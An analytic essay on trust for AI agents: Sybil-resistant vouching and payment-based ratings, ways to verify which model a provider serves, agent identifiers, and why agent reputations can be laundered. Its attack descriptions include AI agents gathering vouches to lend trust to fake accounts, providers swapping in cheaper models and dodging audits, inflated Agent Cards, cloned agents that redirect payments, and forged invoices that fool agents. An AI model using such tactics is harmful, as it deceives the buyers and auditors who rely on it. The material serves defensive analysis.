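Dev is an honest stranger. You can send 4 units to Dev through Ann and 5 through Ben, so Dev scores 9. Mallory charmed Ben into vouching for her, and she scores 3. Each of Mallory's fake accounts also scores 3, because everything that reaches it must pass through the link from Ben to Mallory. Adding another thousand accounts, or raising the capacities among them to a million, doesn't change these scores. A rule that only counted vouches would give each fake account 100 and Dev 2.

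The cap applies to each fake account separately, so a buyer who risks $3 with each of 100 fakes could lose $300 in total. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore classifies maximum flow as vulnerable, because the attacker's combined score grows without limit as the fakes multiply, even though no single score rises. To hold the whole group to 3, you have to use up a pipe's capacity as you rely on it, so that trust placed in one fake account is no longer available for the next.

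Under maximum flow, rankings are less secure than scores. Stannat and colleagues say that maximum flow protects both, but according to Loiseau's slides it protects only scores. A small addition to the example supports Loiseau. Suppose Ann vouches for an honest woman called Eve with a capacity of 2, and Mallory vouches for her with 10. Eve scores 5, because 2 units reach her through Ann and 3 through Mallory. Mallory can't raise her own score of 3, but if she withdraws her vouch, Eve drops to 2 and ranks below her.

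### When the attacker has many friends

Mallory's accounts drew limited trust in the example because she fooled only Ben. If she had also talked Ann into a vouch worth 3, they could have drawn 6, and if she had fooled enough of your friends, they could have drawn 16, which is all the trust you gave out. Defences that look for fake accounts in social networks generally rely on attackers having few links to honest people, however many they have to one another.

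Trusting a vouch used to be a reasonable bet because friendship takes time. If one person in 200 would vouch for a pleasant stranger after a month of chatting, a swindler who can keep up 20 such friendships has about a one in ten chance of getting at least one vouch. Software that keeps up 10,000 friendships would get 50 vouches on average.

I know of no measurement of how many vouches an AI agent can actually collect, but the ingredients exist.

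Several language models in the conversation tests passed as human more than half the time, and the agent Kai Gritun got code accepted by several major software projects within two weeks. An agent like that can earn a vouch by being useful, without deceiving anyone, and then pass that trust on to whatever else its operator runs.

A network can accept a vouch only from someone who has met the newcomer in person, which shuts out software and anyone who lives far from the other members. It can also make each vouch cost money.

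### Payments as vouches

Ramji and colleagues at Circle Research, part of a company that issues digital dollars, developed Anduin, a rating based on agents' payment records. It in effect treats a purchase as a vouch, so trust runs from a buyer through the sellers it already uses, and their other customers, to sellers it hasn't tried. The strongest version of the rating is a form of maximum flow, the most that can pass through a network of pipes, where each pipe's capacity is the money spent. They prove that a fake seller's rating can't exceed what its operator has spent with honest sellers, however many accounts the operator creates.

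They compared the cost of pushing a fake seller up the rankings of 813 buyers, who had spent $41,331 between them:

| Ranking rule | How often it put the buyer's next new seller first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Money spent by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of shared customers, the standard similarity rule | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
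| Anduin, strongest version | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Anduin predicts about as well as the standard rule and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Ranking first with all 813 buyers would cost an attacker 20% of what those buyers had spent, but targeting a single buyer can cost proportionally less. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could rank first with it for $291, or 2.3% of that. An agent that picks from the top 25 sellers instead of always taking the first is also much easier to reach, since a place in every buyer's top 25 costs 1.3% of the buyers' spending.

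The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers a buyer already uses. An attacker that controls one can have fake customers pay that seller and get the money back, less a fee of about two cents per payment. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the fake seller. A seller that serves people properly for three months and then starts cheating has earned its rating, so the cost figures don't apply to it.

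Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the different days on which a buyer returned to a seller, instead of the money spent. This gave the best predictions of all, ranking the right seller first 25.5% of the time. Faking these return visits takes time, as faking an account's age does, and the researchers didn't estimate the cost of waiting.

The system works poorly for newcomers. A buyer with no purchases gets no ratings, so Ramji and colleagues suggest starting from a list of vetted sellers. One payment is enough to begin a personal ranking. A new seller has no rating until another customer pays it. Most buyers also provide little data. Of 136,646 buyers in a 90-day period, only 3,656 bought anything in the following 30 days. The test covered the 813 who went on to try an established seller that was new to them.

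### Capping the loss

*AgentValve* uses the same kind of network to decide whether a payment may go through. In the example above, you could pay $3 to one of Mallory's fake accounts, and the system would lock the 3 units of capacity between Ben and Mallory. A payment to any of the other 99 would fail until you had reported on the first. A good report unlocks the capacity and adds a direct link worth $3 from you to the seller. A bad report destroys the capacity along the whole route, including half of your 6 units of trust in Ben, so you trust him less for having vouched for Mallory. All the fake accounts share one cap, which solves the problem that Stannat and colleagues raise.

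In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the money at risk stayed at the cap. It grew with the number of fakes under two simpler rules that add up everyone's feedback. These results follow from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software works as intended. They can't measure how much trust real attackers would win from honest buyers.

The cap limits what buyers can lose at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. If Mallory cheats you and you don't notice before the reporting deadline, the system treats your silence as neutral and unlocks the capacity, so she can take another $3. Dishonest buyers can also pay honest sellers and then file bad reports, which destroy trust between honest members. If routes can have up to ten links, each dollar these buyers have paid to honest sellers can destroy at most $9 of that trust.

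The system also rejects many honest payments. In a network built from six months of Ethereum transactions, with 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, it approved at best half of 100 sample payments. For 44 of them, the network had too little trust to carry the payment by any route. On a much denser artificial network, it approved nearly all payments. Approving a payment over a single link costs between 4 and 21 cents on Ethereum, which is too much for the one-cent purchases that dominate Anduin's data but might be acceptable for a $200 order.

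A new seller pays a non-refundable fee and receives the same amount of trust from a "TrustRoot", an account that the system's founders chose in advance. A seller who pays $20 and immediately cheats a customer of $20 only recovers the fee. The fee works like the dues that newcomers pay where new names are easy to get. Each honest sale adds to the trust a seller could later abuse, so the scheme still depends on future sales being worth more than one theft. A new buyer can make a first purchase through a TrustRoot without any trust of its own. The TrustRoots must be honest, so the scheme keeps a little of the central authority that Douceur said a network would need.

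*Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes making newcomers wait instead of pay. It would rank AI agents partly by other agents' reports and give each new identifier little influence at first, raising it over several reporting periods. But it recommends hourly periods within a marketplace, so the wait could be as short as an afternoon. Agents can shorten the wait by putting down a deposit or proving what software they run.

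### Networks of people

BrightID is a phone app meant to show that each member is one distinct person, without the documents or iris scans that enrolment-based credentials need. Members confirm people they know, typically by scanning a code on each other's phones, and software then checks the resulting network for clusters that look fake. Its early method spread trust outward from chosen starting accounts, an approach consistent with Cheng and Friedman's result. A newcomer who knew no members could join a scheduled video call, where a host looked at the people on screen and approved them.

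Friends are good at judging whether somebody is a person but much worse at judging whether he has only one account. A man with relatives in one town, colleagues in another and a chess club could ask each group to confirm a different account, and everybody would truthfully say that they know him. This is Douceur's timing problem again, since no group sees which account he shows the others. Friends also can't see who uses the account afterwards, which is the weakness that made Idena's hidden pools possible.

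Newcomers to Proof of Humanity, a register on the Ethereum blockchain, must submit a video and a deposit and have a member vouch for them. Anyone can challenge an entry, and members who vouch for a fake or a duplicate risk losing their own place. That should make members careful, but it also gives them a reason to refuse anyone they don't know well, and a newcomer without friends on the register has to find a stranger willing to take the risk.

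### Vouching for code

Open-source projects turned to vouching in 2026 because AI had made it easy to send them bad code. In February, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, published a tool called Vouch. Projects using it keep approved contributors in a plain text list, and the tool can automatically close submissions from anyone not on the list. Maintainers can also "denounce" people to keep them out. Ghostty asks newcomers to say briefly, in their own words, what they want to change and why, and then wait for a maintainer to approve them.

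Asking for a short introduction is gentler on beginners than turning off outside submissions altogether, as some projects have done. Beginners don't need a friend on the project or a history elsewhere, and a maintainer can read an introduction much faster than a thousand lines of code. But a language model can write an introduction too, so the request mainly deters people who submit code in bulk and don't want to take an extra step. If they automate that step, maintainers will have to sort through a pile of introductions instead.

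Projects can also accept contributors from one another's lists, so an honest newcomer has to earn approval only once. But if a project accepts every name on a partner's list, one vouch is enough to get in, and an attacker only has to find the least careful project. The lists record only yes or no, with no capacities to limit how many accounts one project can vouch for. If a careless project approves a hundred accounts belonging to one person, all hundred get into every project that accepts its list. A project could limit the damage by accepting only names that appear on three independent lists, but most beginners would then have to wait for approval again.

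A vouch here mostly means that the contributor's work looked worth reading. Kai Gritun would probably have qualified, since maintainers had already merged its code. Accepting it would be right for a project that cares only whether the code is good, but a project that wants to know whether a contributor is a person has to ask somebody who has met them.

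## How can anyone check which AI system they are dealing with?

A company that wants an agent to pay its invoices could start by asking the agent which model it runs on, but the answer is very weak evidence.

### Asking the system

A language model's answers about itself come from its training and the instructions in front of it, and either can make those answers wrong. A model trained on text from another company's model may pick up that model's name. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer when researchers probed them. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. In *STEMMA* (2026), a set of adversarial tests, the models that misidentified themselves mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

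Models that reason before answering are better at identifying themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four of them in 320 trials, and they named the right family in 314, but none gave its exact name. A customer who paid for the largest model in a family would therefore get the same family name in reply even if they had been given the smallest.

Even a model that knows its own name will usually use whatever name its operator gives it. Westwood's survey agent, prompted to play an invented person, likewise always claimed to be human. An operator can usually get an agent to claim a famous model's name by adding one sentence to its prompt. The honest agent and the impostor then give the same answer, so the answer is almost no evidence of which one is responding (the likelihood ratio is about 1).

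The operator may also be honestly mistaken about which model its agent uses. Many operators rent their models through routing services, which pass each request on to one of several providers. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that the routing service can secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker can tamper with the text on its way back. Either would deceive the operator along with everyone else.

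### Comparing answers with a known copy

Models differ in how they answer the same questions, so a verifier can question the system and compare its answers with those of a model she is sure of. Fingerprinting uses these differences to work out which of many known models wrote a text. Some developers also add a fingerprint by training a model to give a strange reply to a secret prompt. Model equality testing checks only whether a provider's answers and those of a reference copy could have come from the same model with the same settings.

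Providers can save money at the customer's expense by using smaller models at busy times, shortening the context, reducing reasoning, using cheaper hidden instructions, or reusing cached answers to similar questions (Song, *FlashProve-Next*, 2026). They can also quantize a model, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) with fewer digits. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites evidence that fingerprinting misses quantized substitutes, which keep most of the original's behavior. Equality tests are better suited to detecting them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, who introduced model equality testing in 2024, found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released.

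#### A worked example

Suppose a customer pays a provider for access to a model whose weights are public, so she can also run her own copy. She asks her copy several thousand times to name a colour in one word, and it says "blue" 60% of the time. She then sends the provider the same question 200 times, in separate conversations.

If the provider runs the same model, she should get about 200 × 0.6 = 120 blues, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 6.9. She decides beforehand to raise the alarm at 108 blues or fewer, which an honest provider would produce about 5% of the time. She gets 84, more than five standard deviations below the expected 120. An honest provider would produce a count that low less than once in a million audits.

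A provider that swaps only some of the answers is much harder to catch. Suppose it sends one request in ten to a cheaper model that answers "blue" 40% of the time. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, so she should expect 116 blues in 200 answers, and the count falls to 108 or below only about 14% of the time. She would need about 3,700 answers to catch this provider in four audits out of five. About 100 answers are enough if she uses a question that gets a particular answer 90% of the time from the real model and 10% of the time from the substitute.

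A longer audit is also more sensitive to harmless differences. Providers run the same model on different chips and software, and they may use a different temperature, the setting that controls how much chance goes into the choice of words. Suppose an honest provider's settings lower the rate of "blue" to 56%. This provider would fail the 200-answer audit about 31% of the time, and would almost always fail a 3,700-answer audit with the same 5% allowance for chance. The longer audit correctly detects a difference, but the customer wanted to know whether she was getting the model she paid for.

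#### What the better tests can do

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. Its evaluation used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services that offered one of two open models. The test wrongly flagged each honest service at most 6.9% of the time. When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the test caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. With 200 requests, other tests that had to accept the same honest settings had no power to detect that 10% swap.

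*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also separates the harmful change from the harmless one. Its measure of departure from the reference was 0.53 for a different model and 0.04 for the same model at a neighbouring temperature. The test was less reliable at detecting differences in quantization. It could always tell two providers of one Qwen model apart, but it scored 0.67 for two providers of DeepSeek-V3.2, where 0.5 means guessing. Each level of precision came from a different provider, so some other difference between the companies may explain even these results.

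A single flag from such a test justifies further checks but does not prove fraud. If the false-alarm rate is 6.9% and the audits are independent, a customer who audits an honest provider every month has about a 58% chance of wrongly flagging it at least once a year.

Even an audit that uses 3,700 one-word answers is cheap, and the main expense is the reference copy of the model. Only the developer has a reference copy of a closed model, so a customer can check a reseller against the developer's own service but can't check the developer. Providers may also recognise audit questions and send them to the real model, or edit the answers before returning them. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) therefore describes audits of output or style alone as easy to thwart.

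A reference copy is also of limited use to the invoice company, because without the operator's instructions, tools and stored memory it would answer differently even if the model were the same. The company can instead compare the agent's performance over time. It can save the agent's answers to fifty sample invoices on the day it hires the agent, then send similar invoices every month. A sudden drop in accuracy would show that the model, instructions or tools had changed, but not which. These results form a small track record that the company controls and outside raters can't inflate.

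### Having the hardware sign for the software

Attestation replaces guesses from behaviour with a signed statement about the software itself. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The steps are roughly these:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor.
2. When software starts in the sealed environment, the processor computes a measurement of it, which is a short code that changes completely if anybody changes one character of what was loaded.
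3. A customer sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs a report containing that number and the measurement. The random number stops the operator from replaying an old report.
4. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the measurement matches one on a list of approved software.

Large models run mainly on graphics chips, and Nvidia's recent chips can join the sealed environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a chain in which the main processor and the graphics chip each supply a report. The graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain passes verification.

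This method adds little delay. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the encryption between the two chips slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by under 7% and a 70-billion-parameter one by almost nothing. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the services through which Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models let ordinary customers verify answers this way. It estimates that the companies could offer this within two or three years if a regulator required it.

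A valid report shows that a genuine chip started the approved software. Its strength depends on the sealed environment, how current the list of approved software is, and the manufacturer's security, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Song adds that the method ties customers to particular chips. The report must also be linked to the reply. Otherwise, an operator could show a customer a report from a machine running the approved software and answer her from a different one. A signing key that exists only inside the sealed environment prevents this, provided the software signs every reply with it.

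The harder problem for agents is that the measurement covers only what the processor loaded at the start. An operator can and should include the model and its instructions, but the agent later reads emails, invoices and web pages, and writes notes to its own memory. If a forged invoice causes the agent to pay the wrong account, the measurement doesn't change. The approved list is also a problem, because a measurement is meaningless until someone the customer trusts has examined the software behind it. An operator who rewrites the instructions every week needs a new examination every week.

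### Proving the computation

With a cryptographic proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code computed from the model's weights, which binds the provider to those weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the customer's prompt, records the intermediate results, and uses them to compute a proof that the committed weights produced this reply to this prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights. In a zero-knowledge version, the proof reveals nothing about them.

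It may seem odd that anyone can check billions of multiplications without redoing them. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a quick way to check such a product. Suppose a provider claims this:

| First matrix | Second matrix | Claimed product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 2 / 3 4 | 5 6 / 7 8 | 19 22 / 43 50 |

The customer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5. She multiplies the second matrix by them and gets 5 × 3 + 6 × 5 = 45 and 7 × 3 + 8 × 5 = 61. She multiplies the first matrix by those results and gets 45 + 2 × 61 = 167 and 3 × 45 + 4 × 61 = 379. She then multiplies the claimed product by 3 and 5 and gets the same numbers, 19 × 3 + 22 × 5 = 167 and 43 × 3 + 50 × 5 = 379, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 23 in place of 22, she would have gotten 172 instead of 167 and caught the error. A provider who can't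 predict her random numbers has almost no chance of producing a wrong product that passes.

For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion steps, while this check takes about 50 million. Real proof systems use more elaborate versions of the idea. They also cover the model's other steps and derive the random numbers from the provider's commitments, so nobody has to be online to choose them.

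#### The falling price

Until recently, proving that a particular model produced an output took too much computation to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds to prove one token (a word or piece of a word) from a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable* (2026), Solberg proved a 4,096-token exchange with a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics chip, for 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

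FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and keeps the weights hidden. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times.

That price is too high for casual chat, but not necessarily for an agent that pays bills. If the agent makes ten model calls of 4,096 tokens for each invoice, Solberg's figures imply that proving them would cost 64 cents and take about 15 minutes on one chip. That is tolerable for a $5,000 payment that isn't due for several days.

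Some methods need less computation but check less. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the record of the computation and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier full proof system, needed 388 seconds for the same 7-billion-parameter model. This spot check can miss a change that affects only a small part of the computation.

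#### What the proofs leave out

Solberg's proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary model arithmetic can round differently from one run to the next. For Qwen2.5-32B, this version's top choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored about 1.5 points lower than the originals on a standard knowledge test. The proofs also aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that roughly 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. They suit auditors of open models, who can accept a 135-megabyte file for each exchange.

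FlashProve has the opposite strengths. It keeps the model's weights secret, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes. By default, though, each proof checks only one token, the one the model gives the highest probability of coming next. Solberg also points out that FlashProve doesn't check the random choice among likely words, and that a reply still passes if the provider cuts it short.

Song tries to prove the computation that providers actually run, including its ordinary rounding, by sampling blocks of it at random. If half the blocks are wrong, each sample has an even chance of hitting one, so 105 samples miss them all with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. The large margin matters because a cheating provider could discard a failed proof and try again. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be only about 1 in 2⁴¹. At the default setting, however, a provider that gets just under half of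 the computation wrong can still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. So far Song has run the full method only on small models, and one with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds.

Song's design also covers hidden instructions, which matter a great deal for agents. The provider commits to them along with the weights, so a customer can confirm that they haven't changed since last month, even though the customer can't read them. For someone relying on an agent's past conduct, knowing that the instructions are unchanged may be more useful than knowing what they say.

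Tools and memory remain difficult to verify. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves a whole agent run at once. For one session with a coding assistant, the proof took about 100 seconds to make and 0.28 seconds to check. But no proof of a computation can show that its inputs were true, and Song explicitly leaves out the truth of what outside tools report. If a supplier database returns a false account number, an agent can process it correctly, with a valid proof, and still send the money to a thief.

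| Check | What a pass supports | Cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | The system behaved like the reference model during the audit | A few hundred to a few thousand requests, and a trusted copy | Requests outside the audit; which part of a configuration changed |
| Attestation | A genuine chip started this software | Under 7% extra running time in one test | Whatever the agent reads or remembers later; flaws in the chip |
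| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced this output from this input | Tens of times the running cost | Whether the input was true; instructions and tools, unless the proof includes them |

All of these are one-shot checks, although a provider could create a continuous record by attaching a proof to every reply. None of them shows a customer who is responsible for the agent.

### Naming the agent or its operator

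*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving each running instance of an AI system, even a single chat session, an ID linked to information that others could look up. A user could see whether the system had a safety certificate. After an accident, an investigator would know whom to question, and anyone who noticed a malfunction could find out who was able to shut the system down. The paper did not settle how to ensure this information was accurate. Engineers have since built several schemes that implement parts of the idea.

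The simplest check uses signed web requests. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at its own web address. The agent signs every web request with the secret key, and a website that receives one fetches the public key and checks the signature. A draft internet standard called Web Bot Auth works this way, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its requests similarly. A valid signature shows that the request came from someone holding the secret key that matches the published one. It doesn't show which model wrote the request or whether anybody has tampered with the agent's instructions.

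Agent Cards come from Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google introduced so that agents from different companies could work together. A card is a short file in which an agent's operator lists its name, its skills and how to reach it. Other agents read the cards to decide which agent to give a job. Because the operator writes the card, it is like a job applicant's CV. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm Trustwave in which a malicious agent could win most of the work by exaggerating its abilities on its card, without breaking any identity check. Operators can sign their cards, but Otsuka and colleagues note that this protects only the card's integrity. A signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the operator wrote it, but not that the operator's claims are true.

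Verifiable credentials bring in another party, an issuer such as an auditor, who checks a claim about an agent and signs it. In AgentDID, whoever controls an agent creates its keys and registers an identifier on a blockchain. When a second agent wants to deal with the first, it sends a fresh random number. The first signs this number together with its credentials, which shows that it holds the key and isn't replaying an old message. Because a credential may be out of date by the time anyone reads it, Xu and colleagues add a live challenge about the agent's present state, including its context and workload. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, delays stayed within seconds and fees below a dollar.

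The live challenge is new and goes further than a signed card. But the design assumes that the issuer and the agent's controller act honestly at the start, so a careless auditor would undermine it just as a careless signer undermines a web of trust. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) identifies a more general gap in identifiers and credentials of this type, which is that they tie a subject to a key without establishing what computation acts under that key.

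Each scheme gives an agent a stable label, and some marketplaces already attach ratings to such labels. A label can keep its track record even if the agent behind it changes.

### Where the standards stand

Official standards work is at an early stage. On 5 February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The paper consists mostly of questions, such as how an organisation should identify its agents and what information an agent's identity needs to include. NIST took comments until 2 April.

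Also in February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which is meant to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the field in April and classed the concept paper as "directional", meaning sound in outline but without instructions to implement. They found no standard that covers an agent's identity from its creation to its retirement. The most mature part is proving that a particular program is running on a particular company's machines, while passing authority along a chain of agents is among the least mature.

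In one survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When several agents share a key, the log records what was done with it but not which agent did it. Problems like this predate AI. A later post in NIST's blog series draws on the public comments and urges companies to build on the identity standards they already have. The second post in the series, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, US agencies still have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

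Even if the project goes well, it is unlikely to help the invoice company much soon, because it focuses on an organisation's own agents and this company is dealing with a stranger's. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the project doesn't aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may.

### Does an agent need a tail number?

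Chan and colleagues compare an ID for an AI system to the way people can identify a particular Boeing 747. Every civil aircraft has a registration mark, usually painted near the tail, that anyone can use to look up its owner, type and serial number. It is natural to want the same for agents, and several of the schemes above attach a similar identifier to them.

People can learn little from an aircraft's tail number alone, since it stays the same even if a mechanic replaces the engine. They can rely on it because of the arrangements around it. In the United States, mechanics must log their work, inspectors examine aircraft at fixed intervals, and owners must file a record of major alterations. The aircraft also carries physical evidence. Engines have serial numbers, repairs leave rivets and patches, and an inspector who distrusts the logbook can open a panel and look. The number also refers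 to a single physical aircraft.

A customer can learn much less about an agent from a bare ID than a passenger can learn about an aircraft from its tail number, and the ID may do harm if she assumes otherwise. The agent's operator can swap the model by editing one line in a settings file, and outsiders still see the same name, signature and card. The customer can't detect the change later unless she happened to be auditing the agent at the time. A thousand copies can also run under one name, half of them with last month's instructions.

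Suzuki built a small agent whose weights are calculated from its secret key, which ties the key to one network. The blockchain it runs on checks the match each time the agent acts, and it rejected a substituted network. The agent ran for more than two days. But it has 416 weights, and because they come from a key, they are in effect random. A useful language model gets its weights from training, so this method can't be used to identify one.

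Commitments are more promising. If a provider publishes a code for its weights and instructions and attaches a proof to each reply, the code works like a serial number that is checked with every reply. Attestation takes less computation but requires customers to trust the chip. Either method would bring the identification of agents closer to that of aircraft than any card or signature does, but neither covers what the agent has read and remembered since it started.

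#### The case for naming the operator anyway

The tail number also tells people whom to call, and none of these objections apply to that use. If a plane drops a panel on someone's roof, the householder doesn't need to know which engine it had, only the owner's name, which is in the registry.

Naming an operator works the same way for agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a complaint from a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026, *Law at the Speed of AI*). The customer didn't have to find out which model ran the chatbot, and an unannounced change of model the week before would not have affected the claim. An operator that must pay for mistakes also has a reason to test a new model before switching, and unlike its customers it can see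 the whole configuration.

Current schemes verify less than they seem to. Blycha and colleagues argue that today's protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. Anyone can register a web address in ten minutes, so an address alone doesn't show who is behind an agent. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person. I think this would help more than any refinement of the Agent Card, though a shell company with no money could also register.

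Knowing who operates an agent also doesn't help predict whether it will read the next invoice correctly. The company can partly make up for this by signing a contract with an operator that has a real address and some money, requiring notice of any change to the model or its instructions, and continuing to send its sample invoices every month in case the operator doesn't give notice.

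## Can an AI agent have a track record?

The fifty sample invoices give the invoice company a private record of one agent. Most buyers will also want to draw on other people's experience, and some marketplaces publish ratings of agents. How well those ratings predict an agent's work depends on what stays the same from one job to the next. If the agent's configuration is fixed, past results can predict its work much as they do for any other machine. They predict far less if the operator can change the configuration without notice, or can abandon the agent's name after a theft and register another. Operators can easily do both today. Also, few of the ratings in one public registry that opened in January 2026 seem to come from real customers.

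### The case against reputations for agents

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation is the wrong tool for governing AI agents. They describe a reputation system as a loop in which a party acts, other people judge the act, their judgements decide who gets the next job, and the prospect of losing jobs keeps the party honest.

One account lists eight conditions for reputation to work. The party has to last, behave consistently and deal with the same community repeatedly. Both the party and the community have to remember what happened, and people who weren't there have to be able to find out. A bad reputation has to harm the party, a new identity has to be hard to get, and onlookers have to learn from seeing others punished.

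In a model by Nowak and Sigmund, people help strangers because observers will later reward them for it. This helping lasts only if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation is greater than the cost of helping divided by the benefit to the recipient. If a favour costs the giver $2 and is worth $10 to the recipient, people have to know the reputation of more than one stranger in five.

People meet most of the conditions, according to Hu and colleagues, because each of them has one body, which carries their memories, suffers when others exclude them and can't be duplicated. They name four features of language-model agents that break the conditions:

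- **Replaceable parts.** An operator can change the model, instructions, tools or memory separately. One name can even hide a whole team of agents running on different models.
- **Shifting personas.** The character an agent shows depends on its instructions and on the conversation. In one experiment they cite, giving a model a persona made its output up to six times as toxic. In another, therapy-like and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times as fast.
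- **Detachable memory.** The model's weights don't change while it works. Anything an agent retains about a bad review sits in a file that the operator can edit or delete.
- **Free copies.** Anyone with the files can run a thousand identical agents, and can replace a banned one in seconds.

They illustrate the third feature with a "virtual jail", in which an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been punished for cheating. The agent may well apologize and promise to reform, but it loses the lesson when the context resets. In a survey they cite, many of the 3,559 participants wanted to punish AI systems for misconduct while accepting that punishment would neither deter the systems nor give them what they deserved.

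*Dissociative Identity* takes its title from the psychiatric disorder in which one person has several distinct personality states. It compares rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score, because the score attaches to a name while a different actor may be behind that name each time. Courts have never settled how to hold these patients responsible, and an agent doesn't even have a single body, as each patient does.

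### Three ways to launder a record

If an agent's name is not reliably tied to its behaviour, an operator can exploit that. Hu and colleagues describe three ways to do so, which they call laundering.

In the first, the operator changes the configuration and keeps the name. The invoice agent earned its four hundred ratings with an expensive model, and the operator now runs a cheap one under the same ratings. Such a change needn't be dishonest. Cloud companies routinely update the models they host, so an agent's behaviour can change without its operator doing anything.

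The second is to start afresh. An operator whose agent has a bad record deletes the agent and launches an identical one under a new name. This is the old problem of cheap pseudonyms, except that software can run a hundred new accounts at once, while a human cheat has to do the work of running each one.

The third is to clone a trusted agent. An attacker can build a fair imitation without seeing the original's weights by sending the original many questions and training another model on the answers. The attacker then modifies the imitation and offers it under a new name, hoping buyers will trust it because it behaves like the agent they know.

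Cloning does less damage to public ratings than the other two methods, because the ratings stay with the original's identifier and the clone starts with none. It is a greater threat to a buyer's own tests. A clone that handles ordinary invoices exactly as the original does, but redirects payments to one supplier, would probably pass all fifty samples.

Operators can also build a record quickly in order to exploit it, which Hu and colleagues call "speed washing". An agent completes many small jobs in a few hours, then uses the resulting score to win one large job and cheats on it.

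### Prediction without fear

Reputation helps predict behaviour and gives an incentive to behave well, and most of the argument about punishment concerns only the incentive. Brakes don't respond to incentives, but a fleet manager can still use a lorry's braking record over a hundred thousand miles to decide whether to buy the same brakes again. An agent's record should be useful in the same way if its model, instructions and tools stay fixed and its work stays similar.

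Suppose the invoice agent has processed 400 invoices without a mistake. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be only 1.8%, so a rate that high is unlikely. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance would be about 13%, so the buyer can't rule that rate out. The only thing this calculation assumes about the agent is that it keeps working the same way.

Copying an agent even helps build its track record. If a thousand copies with the same configuration each process 400 invoices, a buyer hiring another copy can use all 400,000 results, more than any human bookkeeper could accumulate in a lifetime. But the copies share weaknesses, so a forged invoice that fools one will probably fool the rest.

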